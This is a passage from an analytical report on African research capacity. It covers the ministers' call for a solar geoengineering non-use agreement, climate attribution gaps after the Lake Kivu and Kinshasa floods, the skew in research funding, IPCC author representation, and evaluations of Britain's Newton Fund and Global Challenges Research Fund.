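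A group of academics proposed a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in January 2022. Under its five commitments, governments would, among other things, stop national funding agencies from supporting the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments and refuse to grant patents. By May 2024 more than 500 scholars had signed the call. Ted Parson, the Los Angeles law professor, warns that such an agreement would bar public funding for research and leave governments unable to make an informed choice. The campaign's own wording is narrower, since it refers to developing technologies, but studying a technology is hard to distinguish from developing it.

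The ministers called for a non-use agreement but did not define it or adopt these terms. They did not endorse a ban on research, research funding or patents, so a modelling team in Benin with a private grant could carry on as before. African diplomats will have to decide what "non-use" means when they negotiate, and scientists still have a chance to influence that decision.

Nobody tabled a resolution on SRM at the Environment Assembly in December 2025, Hassan and Thompson (2025) report in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*. If the African Group mainly wanted to prevent another Swiss-style proposal, it succeeded, but the call for its own agreement made no progress. The Assembly next meets in December 2027. AMCEN's next ordinary session is also due in 2027, jointly with Africa's finance ministers, who may care more about what a position on SRM would cost them.

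The argument continued elsewhere in 2026. In February an American scientific society and international partners announced a platform on the governance of SRM research. In November researchers concluded that international law points towards non-use, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The HOME Alliance used its slogan about Africa and laboratories at the UN climate conference in Turkey, this time against marine geoengineering.

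### Who advised the ministers

Government officials negotiated the drafts of both decisions in an expert group that meets before the ministers do. A director in Senegal's environment ministry chaired the group in 2023, a few months before Senegal briefly sponsored the Swiss proposal, and Mensur Dessie Nuri of Ethiopia chaired it in 2025. After two days of the 2025 meeting, the officials still had not agreed on the Environment Assembly draft, which contains the call for a non-use agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 July 2025* (2025). They settled it later that week, and the ministers adopted it without amendment. The Bulletin gives no reason for the delay, and several drafts on other subjects were also late.

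Three campaign groups that oppose SRM, the ETC Group, the HOME Alliance and the Center for International Environmental Law, had several people at the conference between them, and Degrees had one. The HOME Alliance handed out a 24-page briefing titled "Don't Geoengineer Africa" and demanded a non-use agreement in its two-page summary. ETC Group's *Victory at AMCEN!* (2025) credits its campaigner Barbara Ntambirweki, who was "present throughout pushing hard". Campaigners have an interest in claiming a victory, but the ministers did use their term, "non-use agreement".

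Parson goes further, arguing that the push came from campaigners and hardly at all from governments. He notes that SRM takes up one of 63 resolutions in the declaration and one of 12 points in one of 11 decisions. He is right that it was a minor item. *Ministerial conference outlines Africa's path for climate and environmental action* (Dieto, 2025) lists seven key decisions from the meeting, and SRM is not among them. But a short clause can matter, as the single paragraph from 2023 did in the Nairobi negotiations.

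Parson's other evidence is weaker. He says two campaign groups celebrated the statements nearly two weeks before they were final. The ETC Group's announcement is dated 17 July, the day the ministers adopted the statements, so the delay was presumably due to editing. Parson also works with Degrees, and he would like governments to keep the option of research open.

Hassan (2025), in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, makes a different complaint, that civil society was "largely absent" from the process. This is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' presence and the two-day consultation that a research institute held for outside groups in Nairobi beforehand. Her point about breadth is stronger, because nearly all the organisations that worked on this clause were on one side and the proposal behind it came mainly from universities in Europe and North America.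 Hassan acknowledges that her employer, DSG, is Northern too. Some African groups did support the ministers, including the FIDEP Foundation in Ghana.

There is little sign that funded scientists were involved in the rejection. Some signatories of the Cape Town statement work for governments, so a few ministries could have asked colleagues in government for advice, but it is unclear whether they did.

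### Why the research did not change the outcome

The simplest explanation is that officials never used the research. Parson takes this view and finds no sign in the 2025 texts of the growing research on SRM's effects in Africa. The timing is also consistent with it, since Degrees hired its policy staff and published most of its papers after the Addis Ababa decision. But ministerial declarations rarely cite their sources, so the lack of citations is weak evidence.

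It is also possible that officials knew the findings and still said no. The research gives them grounds to, because a government may reasonably reject SRM if it makes one country's dry season worse while helping its neighbour. McLaren and Corry think many delegates in 2024 understood that models show benefits but doubted that those benefits would occur in practice. This is their interpretation of what they heard as observers. Nobody has produced a briefing note or an interview in which an African official weighs a particular study.

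The best-supported explanation for the decision is concern about power and trust. The ministers named three kinds of risk, and a rainfall model cannot measure two of them, the ethical and the geopolitical. The African Group fought as hard over who would run the repository as over what would go into it. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, report that some delegations were alarmed to learn that a leading SRM researcher co-chaired the scientific programme the United States preferred. Both are founders of the non-use campaign, but McLaren and Corry also describe deep suspicion about what SRM would be used for. Early results from Hosea Patrick, a political scientist who studies African opinion on SRM, show suspicion of Western motives. He compares the ministers' stance to the refusal of many poorer countries to take sides in the Cold War.

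Events have given this suspicion some support. An American start-up released balloons over Mexico without permission, and Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023. Lazard (2026) observes in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering research for strategic advantage. A minister cannot learn from even a good study of Sahel rainfall who would control the aircraft, or what her country could do if they flew despite its objections.

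These explanations overlap. Officials may have ignored the modelling because it did not address their concerns, which would make it credible but not salient in Cash and Clark's terms. If so, more papers of the same kind, or better summaries of them, would make little difference.

The expert group's drafts and the ministries' briefing notes would help to separate the explanations by showing whether anyone cited African studies, and interviews could establish who wrote the clauses. Degrees could also record what officials think before and after its workshops. If many changed their minds on learning the results, ignorance had been the obstacle. McLaren and Corry (2025), in *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock*, suggest that a deal against deployment might make responsible research possible. If African governments won such a deal and then dropped their objection to research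 funding, that would be strong evidence that a lack of trust had been the problem.

### Countries with funded teams

Degrees' money does not appear to have softened governments. The little evidence available suggests that countries with funded teams were no less hostile than others. Benin, Ivory Coast and South Africa had the first African teams. South Africa spoke in the 2024 negotiations, and the observers report no split between it and the rest of the group. Representatives of 53 African countries attended the ministers' meeting in July 2025. Ivory Coast, South Africa and Ghana, which also has a team, spoke there on other subjects, with Ghana asking for more investment in research institutions generally. According to the ETC Group, no African country challenged the text on SRM.

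Guinea and Senegal were the only two African governments to break with the others by sponsoring the Swiss proposal, and neither had a team in the first round. *Solar geoengineering rejected at 6th UN Environment Assembly* (Njagi, 2024) names Botswana, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Gabon and Somalia as opponents of the draft, none of which had a team in that round either. These are too few countries to establish a pattern, and because African governments negotiate as a bloc, their differences are hidden. Outside Africa, Pakistan was among the fiercest critics in 2024, although the founders of Degrees had held one of their early meetings there.

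Private opinion seems more varied than the official position. At the December 2025 Assembly, Hassan and Thompson met Africans who wanted a moratorium, and others who feared that refusing to learn about SRM would leave the decision to stronger countries. But they spoke mostly to civil society and youth groups, which do not instruct negotiators.

### The capacity to govern

In *Building capacity to govern emerging climate intervention technologies*, Dove, Jinnah and Talati (2024) distinguish the capacity to research SRM from the capacity to govern it, and argue that each needs its own support. This distinction is one way to think about the gap between scientists and ministries. They define governance capacity building as strengthening the knowledge, skills, tools and resources that people need to make rules or take part in making them.

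Dove (2024), in *Governance Capacity Building*, gives the example of an environment ministry that wants to license outdoor experiments. It needs staff who can design a permit, judge applications, inspect sites and punish breaches. If the ministry consults the public, people need to understand roughly what an experiment involves and how to make their objections count. Campaign groups need to be able to organise a national discussion, and someone has to work out the country's interests and defend them abroad. A hydrologist with a Degrees grant can inform all of these tasks but can't perform them.

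African governments had considerable capacity to negotiate as a group. Small delegations at the Environment Assembly often cannot follow all the resolutions that concern them, so the African Group appointed one representative and drafted its own text. But it made little visible use of African research, and the scientists who produced that research had little capacity to negotiate. Governing solar geoengineering also requires the ability to license or stop experiments, and it is much less clear how many African ministries could do that.

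Dove and colleagues criticise what they call the classic model of capacity building, in which people attend short, uncoordinated technical workshops. They prefer a long process in which the recipients decide what they need and keep control. Degrees funds research instead of workshops, but years of running climate models will not teach anyone to draft a permit. Its Ghanaian team on national guidance comes closer to building that kind of skill. Similarly, a country could train excellent chatbot testers and still have nobody in its health ministry who can write an AI safety requirement into a contract.

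Their argument also suits DSG, which builds this kind of capacity. Talati founded the organisation and Dove was a research fellow there. Dove openly acknowledges that it is difficult to hand over control when a Northern organisation has started the programme and pays for it. A ministry that distrusts foreign money for climate modelling has at least as much reason to distrust foreign money for advice on its national interest.

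## Climate science in Africa and seats on the IPCC

Climate science gives a more direct test of whether a lack of local research capacity makes risk assessment worse. Meteorologists have a standard method for estimating how much climate change contributed to a flood or heatwave, but it fails in parts of Africa because weather records are lacking. The IPCC, the UN climate panel on which governments have modelled new AI panels, has tried since its early years to recruit more authors from poorer countries. It has largely succeeded in giving them seats, but it is much less clear how often their participation has changed a finding.

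### How scientists attribute a flood to climate change

Extreme event attribution estimates how much more or less likely climate change made a particular kind of weather. Because heavy rain also falls without human emissions, scientists compare two probabilities. p₁ is the chance, in today's climate, of rain at least as heavy as the rain that fell, and p₀ is the chance of the same rain in a climate without human emissions. The probability ratio is p₁/p₀. If such rain now has a 2% chance of falling in any year and would otherwise have had a 1% chance, the ratio is 2, which means climate change doubled its probability. Scientists can also hold the probability fixed and estimate how much heavier the rain has become.

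World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, follows the eight steps set out in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020). First, the group chooses an event because of the harm it did, regardless of the result it expects, and checks that a study is feasible, which requires local partners, enough past observations, and climate models that can reproduce that kind of weather. Second, it defines the event as a single number, such as the most rain to fall in five days over one river basin. Third, it uses historical records to estimate how rare the event is and whether it has become more common as the world has warmed. Fourth, it tests the climate models against those records and drops the ones that get the local weather wrong.

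The researchers calculate the probabilities only after these steps, by comparing simulations of today's climate with simulations of a world without the emissions. In the last three steps, they combine the results from models and observations, examine why people were at risk, and explain the findings to the public.

Every step before the calculation therefore depends on weather records. Judging whether a downpour is a once-in-fifty-years event requires decades of daily readings, as does checking whether a climate model is accurate for that place.

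### Lake Kivu, May 2023

In early May 2023, floods and landslides around Lake Kivu killed at least 595 people, 460 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 135 in Rwanda. World Weather Attribution assembled researchers from both countries, Kenya, the United States and Europe to study the disaster. Their study, *Limited data prevent assessment of role of climate change in deadly floods*, gives no probability ratio because the team could not establish when and where the rain had fallen. Five standard rainfall datasets differed on how much rain fell and where it was heaviest. The team still looked for long-term trends, but found that heavy rain was increasing in some datasets, decreasing in others and unchanged in the rest.

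The two sides of the lake make a rough natural experiment. Rwanda has weather stations near the eastern shore. Friederike Otto, who co-founded World Weather Attribution, wrote in African Arguments' *Without warning* that researchers from Rwanda's meteorological agency traced the flooding there to rain that fell between 8 pm on 2 May and 9 am the next day. Fink, Ayabagabo and colleagues (2024) later reported in *The Role of Tropical Waves in the May 2023 Extreme Rainfall Event* that two of the country's automated stations recorded 182 mm and 177 mm in 24 hours. The DRC, where more than three-quarters of the deaths occurred, has few stations and none near the lake, so nobody knows how much rain fell there. Flooding on that side began in late April, when the Rwandan stations had recorded no major rain, and more followed on 4 and 5 May that the rain recorded in Rwanda could not explain.

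The study had Congolese and Rwandan scientists but lacked instruments and long records, which are also part of research capacity and which a training course cannot supply. Even in Rwanda, the team could use station data to establish only the immediate cause of the flood. It could not determine whether climate change had made the flood more likely, partly because climate models perform badly in the region.

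Two years later the same problem arose in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, where floods in April 2025 killed at least 33 people. One rainfall dataset suggested that climate change had made such rain much more likely, and two showed no change. Two weather stations in the city did have long records, which according to EcoWatch showed rain becoming up to 19% more intense since 1960. But those records stopped in 2023 and conflicted with the other datasets, so the researchers again did not say whether climate change had played a role.

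Kinshasa's officials may not have needed an estimate of how much climate change had altered the likelihood of the rain. World Weather Attribution's *High vulnerability and exposure main driver behind Kinshasa’s deadly floods* estimates that similar rain now falls about every second year. Around 70% of the urban population lives in dense informal housing, much of it on land prone to floods and landslides, and waste often blocks the drains, which a government can clear without knowing climate change's effect on the rain. The missing estimate matters more for planning decades ahead, and perhaps for funding, since Otto argues that countries without attribution studies may find it harder to claim from the UN fund for climate damage.

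Attribution is possible in other parts of Africa. The same group found that warming had made seasonal downpours 5–20% more intense across the Niger and Lake Chad basins, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Climate change worsened rains in flood-hit African regions, scientists say*. The shortage of weather stations is extreme in Central Africa but affects the whole continent. Germany has more reporting weather stations than all of Africa, according to Eos' *Building Better Weather Networks*.

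Otto, Harrington and colleagues described the problem in *Challenges to understanding extreme weather changes in lower income countries* (2020), three years before the Kivu floods. They wrote that scientists "simply cannot attribute these events" with the usual method, and expected the barriers to last. Very few researchers had studied the East African drought of 2010–11 or Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar in 2008. The paper also cites a bias in expertise as a cause, according to *Attribution scientists' note-to-self* (2020), a summary from the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre. Visiting scientists who do not know a region frame their studies less usefully, so the paper recommends PhD programmes that favour applicants from the places with the most damaging weather. Such programmes would improve the choice of research questions, but would not have helped much at Lake Kivu.

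People can also mistake a lack of records for a lack of harm. Otto told The Spokesman-Review for *Deaths, costs of climate-linked disasters may be grossly undercounted* that the main disasters database contains 11 heatwaves for all of Africa. Anyone ranking the world's heat risks from that database would conclude that Africa has hardly any. AI safety researchers can often run a model again, whereas nobody can go back and measure the rain of May 2023. But if no one in a country records the harm that AI systems do there, a global list of AI incidents will likewise understate it.

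### Where the research money went

*Funding flows for climate change research on Africa* (Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues, 2021) examines who gets paid to study the African climate. The team used Dimensions, the largest database of research grants, which holds 4.5 million grants worth $1.51 trillion from 521 funders between 1990 and 2020. They searched titles and abstracts for a climate term and the name of an African country or region, and found 2,319 projects worth $1.23 billion. Five people then spent three weeks reading the results to classify the projects and remove accidental matches, which reduced the total to $620 million.

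Institutions in Europe and North America received 78% of this money. African institutions received 14.5%, or about $89 million, which is less than $3 million a year.

The split probably exaggerates the difference in spending. Overland and colleagues assigned each joint project to the country of its lead institution, so a grant led by a British university counted as entirely British even if half the money went to a partner in Nairobi. Only one of the 521 funders is African, South Africa's National Research Foundation, and the database omits research that aid agencies and charities pay for directly. Overland and colleagues doubt that the missing African funders matter much, because most African governments spend little on research. The 14.5% is best read as the share of the money that African institutions controlled. That share still matters because the lead institution usually has the most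 say over the research questions, and British, European and American funders often require the lead to be from their own country or region.

African scientists have a larger share by another measure. Research Professional News' *Less than half of research papers had African authors* describes an analysis from the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, which found that 42% of papers on the African climate up to October 2018 involved a researcher at an African institution. African scientists seem to take part in far more projects than they lead.

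The money also went to places that researchers already knew well. South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania, Ethiopia and Ghana were the most studied countries, and a country's vulnerability to climate change had almost no correlation (0.09) with the funding for climate research on that country. Overland and colleagues borrow the term "streetlight effect" for researchers' habit of choosing subjects that are convenient or rich in data. The DRC, with more than twice Kenya's population and the world's second-largest rainforest, was the subject of about $7 million of research in 31 years. More grants might not have put a rain gauge beside Lake Kivu, since a national weather service normally pays for those. But researchers tend to avoid countries without data, which leaves fewer people to press for its collection.

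### How the IPCC chooses its authors

Every five to seven years, the IPCC's unpaid authors assess what other scientists have published. The IPCC does no research of its own, so a region with few studies will get a thin assessment, however many of its scientists are authors.

Governments and international organisations nominate the experts. In each country a "focal point", often the environment ministry or weather service, collects applications and forwards some of them. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of 34 that guides its work, then chooses the teams. It considers publications and citations, as well as region, gender and whether a candidate has been an author before. In *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021), one participant said their group had chosen in three rounds. The group voted for the best-qualified scientists, then added people to improve the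 regional balance and diversity, and kept the last 20% or so of places for missing disciplines.

Many candidates from poorer countries never reach the Bureau. In a survey about the 2007 fourth assessment, half of the developing and transition countries that replied had nominated nobody, while over 90% of developed countries had made nominations. Only 38 of the 194 member countries replied, and *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a chapter of a book about the IPCC, suggests the true picture was worse because those countries were probably more engaged than the rest. Some scientists from poorer countries got round an unresponsive focal point by applying through an international organisation or a richer country.

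The balance has improved a great deal since the first assessment in 1990, when the volume on physical science had one lead author each from Brazil, China and India and none from any other developing country. In the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, 44% of the 721 appointed authors came from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states). For the seventh, due by late 2029, the share is 51% of 664 authors, according to the IPCC (2025). The 664 include the fourteen Degrees grantees.

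That 51% appears to refer to citizenship. In an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon (2025) counted authors by workplace instead. By that measure, 42% are in the global south, which Tandon defines as Africa, Latin America, Asia excluding Japan, and most of Oceania. About 70 authors, roughly a tenth of the total, work in Africa, compared with more than 200 in Europe. Nearly half of the 59 authors based in Britain are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile.

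Workplace is a better measure of research capacity than nationality. A Kenyan scientist at a London university may know Kenya's weather better than her colleagues, but her students, grants and supercomputer are in London. Research capacity is also concentrated within Africa. The University of Cape Town has ten of the new authors, more than any other university except Imperial College London.

### Influence inside a chapter

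Each chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, who manage the team and edit the text. The IPCC tries to appoint one from a developed country and one from a developing or transition country, but interviewees in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* consistently described the author from the developed country as leading the work. One reason is that many coordinating authors from rich countries have a research assistant to find papers and manage references, and the IPCC does not fund assistants for the others.

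*The Order of Scientific Assessment* documents several other obstacles. People who are less fluent in English stop interrupting when an argument speeds up. Authors at universities without journal subscriptions cannot read the papers they are supposed to assess. For the fourth assessment, publishers gave the physical science authors free access, but the IPCC struggled to extend this to all authors, and a library for the sixth assessment was still awkward to use. When the pandemic moved meetings online, poor internet connections cut some authors off. Others gave up as the unpaid work grew. The lead authors also invite colleagues to contribute text and data, and in the first four assessments 90% of these contributors came from industrialised countries.

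Fluency and confidence do not always solve the problem. One African author, who said she was as qualified as the others, told researchers, "I was never listened to".

Some participants give a less sympathetic explanation. A coordinating author on the fourth assessment complained that half of the chapter's lead authors "were not competent", and blamed "politically correct appointments" of scientists from developing countries. A lead author from a developing country admitted having been out of their depth, along with the others from such countries. A respondent to a later survey argued that universities and laboratories should correct the imbalance, and that the IPCC should choose on merit. The funding figures support the view that the problem lies in universities and laboratories, but not the case for choosing on merit, because publications and citations partly measure how well a scientist's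 university could fund her.

Much of this evidence is old. Many of the interviews date from 2010 and 2011, and in 2018 the IPCC adopted a code of conduct and trained the physical science team in inclusive ways of working. But complaints have continued. Caretta and Maharaj, who both wrote for the sixth assessment, argued in *Diversity in IPCC author’s composition does not equate to inclusion* (2024) that the head count hides the problem. *Adverse Climate*, an essay by a group of IPCC authors, collects accounts of exclusion during the same assessment, mainly from the volume on the impacts of climate change. The IPCC's leaders seem to accept some of the criticism. Its chair, Jim Skea, said in *We’re not quite there yet* (African Arguments, 2024) that the quality of participation was now a priority, and Maharaj is on the list for the IPCC's *Expert Meeting on Gender, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusivity*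 (2026).

These accounts come from people who chose to speak, and they cannot establish how common the experience is or how it affected the text. The IPCC publishes its drafts and the reviewers' comments, so a researcher could trace whose suggestions were included in the final version, but nobody seems to have done this by region.

### When a finding changed

A seat can be worth having even if it changes no findings. The IPCC's first chairman, Bert Bolin, observed that many developing countries did not trust assessments their own scientists had not worked on. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees thought six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. This is quite a strong argument about legitimacy. Whether regional authors also improve the science is a separate question that needs examples.

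In 1995, developing countries' delegations objected to an economics chapter in the IPCC's second assessment that valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. The dispute held up the volume at the approval stage. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* notes that better handling of the reviewers' comments could have prevented it, which implies that reviewers had raised the problem earlier and the authors had not acted. Governments can hold up a volume because they must approve its summary for policymakers, and *The Politics of Approval*, from the same book, describes the approval sessions as the place where delegations challenge the North's dominance. But delegations have to be present to do this. The March 2023 session for the sixth assessment's final summary ended two and a half days late, and many developing countries missed the end because nobody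 would pay for their delegates to stay, according to *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*.

Indian rice fields provide the best candidate for a case where local measurements changed an IPCC estimate. Bacteria in flooded paddies produce methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. According to Down To Earth's *A lot of gas*, the IPCC estimated annual emissions from paddies at 110 million tonnes in 1990, 60 million in 1992 and 37 million in a later report. In the same article, an Indian scientist named Sinha argued that the first figure was far too high because it relied on a few studies from temperate climates.

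Indian scientists had found much lower emissions. Their early measurements put the national total at about 3 million tonnes a year, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate was about 38 million. They reported their figure at IPCC meetings, but Parashar (1994) conceded in *Methane budget from paddy fields in India* that it rested on limited data. In 1991 the National Physical Laboratory in Delhi therefore organised a national campaign with other institutes and universities to measure emissions in most of the main rice-growing regions. The resulting estimate, reported in a second paper with the same title (1996), was about 4 million tonnes.

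The IPCC's revisions fit the Indian work in timing and direction, but it is uncertain how much that work contributed to them. The largest cut came by 1992, only a year after the national campaign began, and scientists in other rice-growing countries may also have supplied evidence. Still, the campaign produced measurements, without which an Indian author on the IPCC could only have said that the global figure looked wrong. India could make those measurements because it had a national laboratory, partner institutions across the country and a government willing to back the work.

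No African case seems to be as well documented as this one. The closest is the funding study by Overland and colleagues. Two of its seven authors work at the University of Cape Town. The IPCC used the study in the Africa chapter of its sixth assessment, which includes a chart showing how little of the funding for research on Africa's climate goes to African institutions.

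## Large public research programmes and what their evaluations found

Overland and colleagues found that most of the grant money for research on Africa's climate went to institutions in Europe and North America. Britain has run two much larger programmes that were meant to share research between its own scientists and partners in poorer countries. The Newton Fund spent about £642 million with 16 middle-income countries. The Global Challenges Research Fund (GCRF) had a budget of £1.5 billion and supported work in more than 100 countries. Both used aid money, and outside evaluators have studied both at length. They found that many researchers' careers had improved, but that there were rather few changes in policy. They had no comparison group, so they could not show how much the money had contributed to either.

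### How the two funds worked

The Newton Fund began in 2014 and made its last grants in 2021. A typical grant paid for two or three years of work by a British team and a team in the partner country. Partner governments were supposed to match the British money pound for pound, though the fund later allowed them to contribute staff time, equipment or data instead. The official aim was the partner country's economic and social development. But a senior official involved in the launch told Carden, Barnett and colleagues (*Newton Fund Evaluation Final Report*, 2026) that the intent was to use research to strengthen Britain's partnerships with these countries.

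The spending fits the official's account. Half of it, £321 million, went on work with China, India and Brazil. The three African partners (South Africa, Egypt and Kenya) accounted for about £66 million, of which Kenya's share was only £4 million.

GCRF, which ran from 2016 to 2025, reached poorer countries. Of its 3,304 projects, 781 were mainly in low-income countries and 1,357 in lower-middle-income ones, according to *Accelerating impact* (2025), a government summary of the evaluation. Seventeen British funding bodies distributed the money, for research on subjects from fisheries to palliative care. Financial rules required British institutions to hold nearly all of the budget.

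### How the evaluators worked

Itad, a consultancy, led both evaluations for the British government. Its Newton team started in May 2024, three years after the last grants. For part of the study, the team used outcome harvesting, in which evaluators look for changes that have already happened and work backwards to see whether the programme contributed. According to Itad's *Newton Fund Evaluation Annexes to the Impact Evaluation Final Report* (2026), the method can pick up results that nobody planned for. The team chose 50 awards that already showed signs of success and invited 112 people to discuss them, but 71 declined because they had changed jobs or could not remember enough. The fund's country offices had closed, and nobody was responsible for tracking finished projects.

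Carden and colleagues acknowledge that this sample favours good results. It is useful for learning how successes came about, but it cannot show how common they were. The team also did case studies of 52 awards in ten countries, based on 130 interviews. Of these, 110 were with researchers on the projects, and only five were with national stakeholders such as staff of ministries and research councils. Most of the interview evidence about influence on policy therefore comes from people who were trying to have that influence.

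*Evaluation of the Global Challenges Research Fund* (Leavy, Vogel and Hepworth, 2024) examined 36 awards in five groups, covering farming in India, water in Kenya, young people's education and jobs in Lebanon, climate resilience in Vietnam, and the southern Indian Ocean. Using contribution analysis, the evaluators set out the steps by which a project should lead to a change, collected evidence on each step, and judged how much the project contributed. The fund was too varied for a representative sample, and some British award holders refused to share their local partners' contact details. Over five years, the wider evaluation also reviewed 392 awards in depth and surveyed more than 2,300 research teams.

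### Careers, papers and institutions

The Newton Fund helped early-career researchers most. In all ten case-study countries, some went on to more senior work. One Indian PhD student led the development of a hydrological model, presented the findings to government, won further grants and now runs a research group. In Vietnam, researchers gained technical skills but fewer became leaders, apparently because nobody helped them find the next opportunity.

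One of the evaluation's success stories is a Brazilian researcher who built an international reputation through a Newton award and then took a permanent university post in Britain. Brazil lost a scientist, though the move may still help colleagues there. Carden and colleagues count promotions abroad as well as at home, so their finding on careers does not show that people stayed in the region.

Researchers in the partner countries were first authors on 42% of the Newton papers linked to China, 41% for Malaysia and 36% for Brazil, but only 18% for Vietnam and 11% for Jordan. The share appears to be much lower for GCRF. *Accelerating impact* gives a total of 12,571 publications, and reports that researchers from low- and middle-income countries took part in 2,037 and led 591. If the figures cover the same set of papers, these researchers led fewer than 5% of them. That is very low for a fund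 built on partnerships, though the data date from 2021, when many projects were unfinished, and the share may have risen since.

Institutions gained most where research was already strong, as in Brazil, India, Malaysia and South Africa. A biodiversity project built permanent greenhouses in Mato Grosso, in western Brazil, which researchers still use. Nile University in Egypt set up an engineering centre after a project on biodegradable packaging. In 26 of the awards studied, the partnership continued after the grant ended, but elsewhere progress often stalled without further funding.

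Carden and colleagues nevertheless rate the evidence that the fund is helping to strengthen national research systems as "high". Under their scoring rules, a finding gets that rating if it appears consistently in more than one part of the evaluation and in at least 70% of the countries or over 75% of the outcomes. The rating therefore measures agreement between sources, and grant holders in eight countries could all agree that Newton made the difference and still be wrong.

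Itad's *Value for Money Assessment* (2025) of GCRF found no clear link between a project's investment in capacity building and its score for the ability to run research on practical problems. Large, long awards tended to score better, which fits Andy Parker's argument for funding research instead of workshops.

### Who made the decisions

India's Department of Biotechnology had a small team to deal with 18 British organisations, each with its own reporting rules. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder of research, had a team for India alone. British funders therefore sometimes showed their Indian counterparts a funding scheme when it was nearly finished, too late for them to change much. Carden and colleagues base this finding on one senior interview and on accounts from award holders in India, Malaysia and Turkey. The evidence is thin, but the finding is plausible.

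Matched funding seems to have given partners more say. In Malaysia it helped align projects with the needs of local industry, and in China it led to joint decisions about priorities. But nobody kept systematic records of what the partner governments paid, and the poorer ones sometimes paid late or fell short. The fund also favoured institutions that already had international contacts and staff who could write a strong proposal in English.

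Itad, which evaluated the UK's Global Challenges Research Fund (GCRF), found that the fund performed worst on equality, diversity and inclusion. It recommended that future funds require a justification whenever less than half of a grant goes to partners in poorer countries.

Projects could fail when they left local people out. One GCRF team in the Indian Ocean region offered tracking devices to small fishing boats so that rescuers could find them in an emergency. The fishers feared that the authorities would use the devices to watch them, but the team had not consulted them enough to learn this, and the project failed. A similar trial in Madagascar went well, and several African governments have asked about testing the technology.

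### Whether officials used the research

The Newton Fund had little effect on policy. It spent only 15% of its money on turning research into policies or products, and findings often arrived just as a grant was ending. The best-known success is in China, where the government banned the antibiotic colistin from animal feed after Newton-funded research on drug resistance. The researchers had worked closely with policymakers, but their work was only part of the evidence behind the ban. In Peru, a network of more than 500 cheap sensors now feeds the national flood warning system. Successes like these mostly came from teams that had worked together before. Carden and colleagues write in one place that the fund is not yet on track to have a lasting influence on policy, and in another that this is unclear.

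Leavy and colleagues are more positive about GCRF, finding that its projects made "faster progress towards real-world impact than was anticipated". But the expectations came from the fund's own theory of change, its plan for how and roughly when research should lead to results, so if that plan was cautious, almost any progress would look fast.

Their best example is from South Africa, where a new national plan for the sea was about to leave out the customary rights of small-scale fishers. Researchers from the One Ocean Hub, an £18 million GCRF programme, gathered evidence of those rights and helped stage a play about them. After that, fishers could talk to policymakers they would otherwise never have met. Community leaders then used the research in successful legal challenges to companies that were blocking access to fishing grounds. Court cases leave a public record, so outsiders can check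 this claim more easily than a researcher's belief that she influenced a minister.

Another South African project studied how squid respond to warming currents, but the officials who manage the fishery wanted early warning that stocks might collapse. They could not use the results, so the study was not salient in Cash and Clark's terms, though it may well have been credible.

GCRF also did little to connect its own projects. Many award holders first met others working in the same country when the evaluators invited them to a meeting.

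### Value for money without a comparison

Itad scored 81 GCRF awards for value for money and rated 89% adequate or better, where "adequate" means that a project produced the value expected for its cost. Carden and colleagues judged the Newton Fund to be good value, although they had almost no systematic evidence on prices or costs and relied partly on asking people involved whether the fund had met their expectations. The British aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), had been harsher in its 2019 report *The Newton Fund*, which rated the fund amber/red because it lacked strategies to ensure that its spending was a good use of aid. Two years later, ICAI found that the fund's management had improved a great deal.

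These ratings do not measure the difference the money made. The evaluators could count papers, identify partnerships that had lasted and record what researchers said about their influence. But the scientists who won Newton grants were probably among the most able in their countries, and many would have earned promotion over ten years without the grants.

Itad estimates that GCRF projects attracted an average of £4 from other sources for every £1 from the fund, but its estimates ranged from £1 to £5.10 depending on which awards it counted. Award holders reported these amounts themselves, and a strong team might have raised the money without GCRF. The main database also covers British researchers much better than their partners, so Itad had little evidence of whether scientists in poorer countries went on to win grants of their own.

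Funders normally rank proposals, so evaluators could have compared applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, a comparison that would also suit Degrees. There is no sign that anyone did this for either fund.

### The 2021 aid cuts

In 2021 the British government cut its aid spending from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income, citing the cost of the pandemic. Funders delayed or rescheduled most GCRF projects and made no new awards from 2022. Leavy and colleagues found that the cuts especially affected early-career researchers, because projects had less money for training or took on fewer people. Many new networks never became established. One in Lebanon did not produce the research it had planned. Teams looked for other funders but rarely found them.

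The surviving networks relied mainly on the efforts of individuals, who had often known each other before GCRF. One exception was an African network on youth unemployment, which was still active in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa after its grant ended in 2022, with support from an alliance of African universities.

The effects of the cuts are hard to separate from those of the pandemic, which stopped travel and fieldwork in the same period. The pandemic occasionally gave local researchers a larger role. When British scientists could not travel to the Ganges Delta, their project moved money to young Indian researchers, who did the fieldwork.

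The cuts probably damaged partners' trust in Britain, since British funders had promised long-term partnerships and then withdrew money from projects that were already running. But this is less certain because the evidence is indirect. Leavy and colleagues advise that Britain could become a more attractive partner by offering longer funding with "more certainty of continuation". They also report mistrust of Western interference in South Africa, but they attribute it to colonialism, not to the cuts.

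The government plans to cut aid further, to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and Itad's *Smaller budgets, bigger impact?* (2025) forecasts a dramatic fall in aid money for research. An AI safety group that depends on one foundation could face a similar cut.

### Fellowships for African scientists

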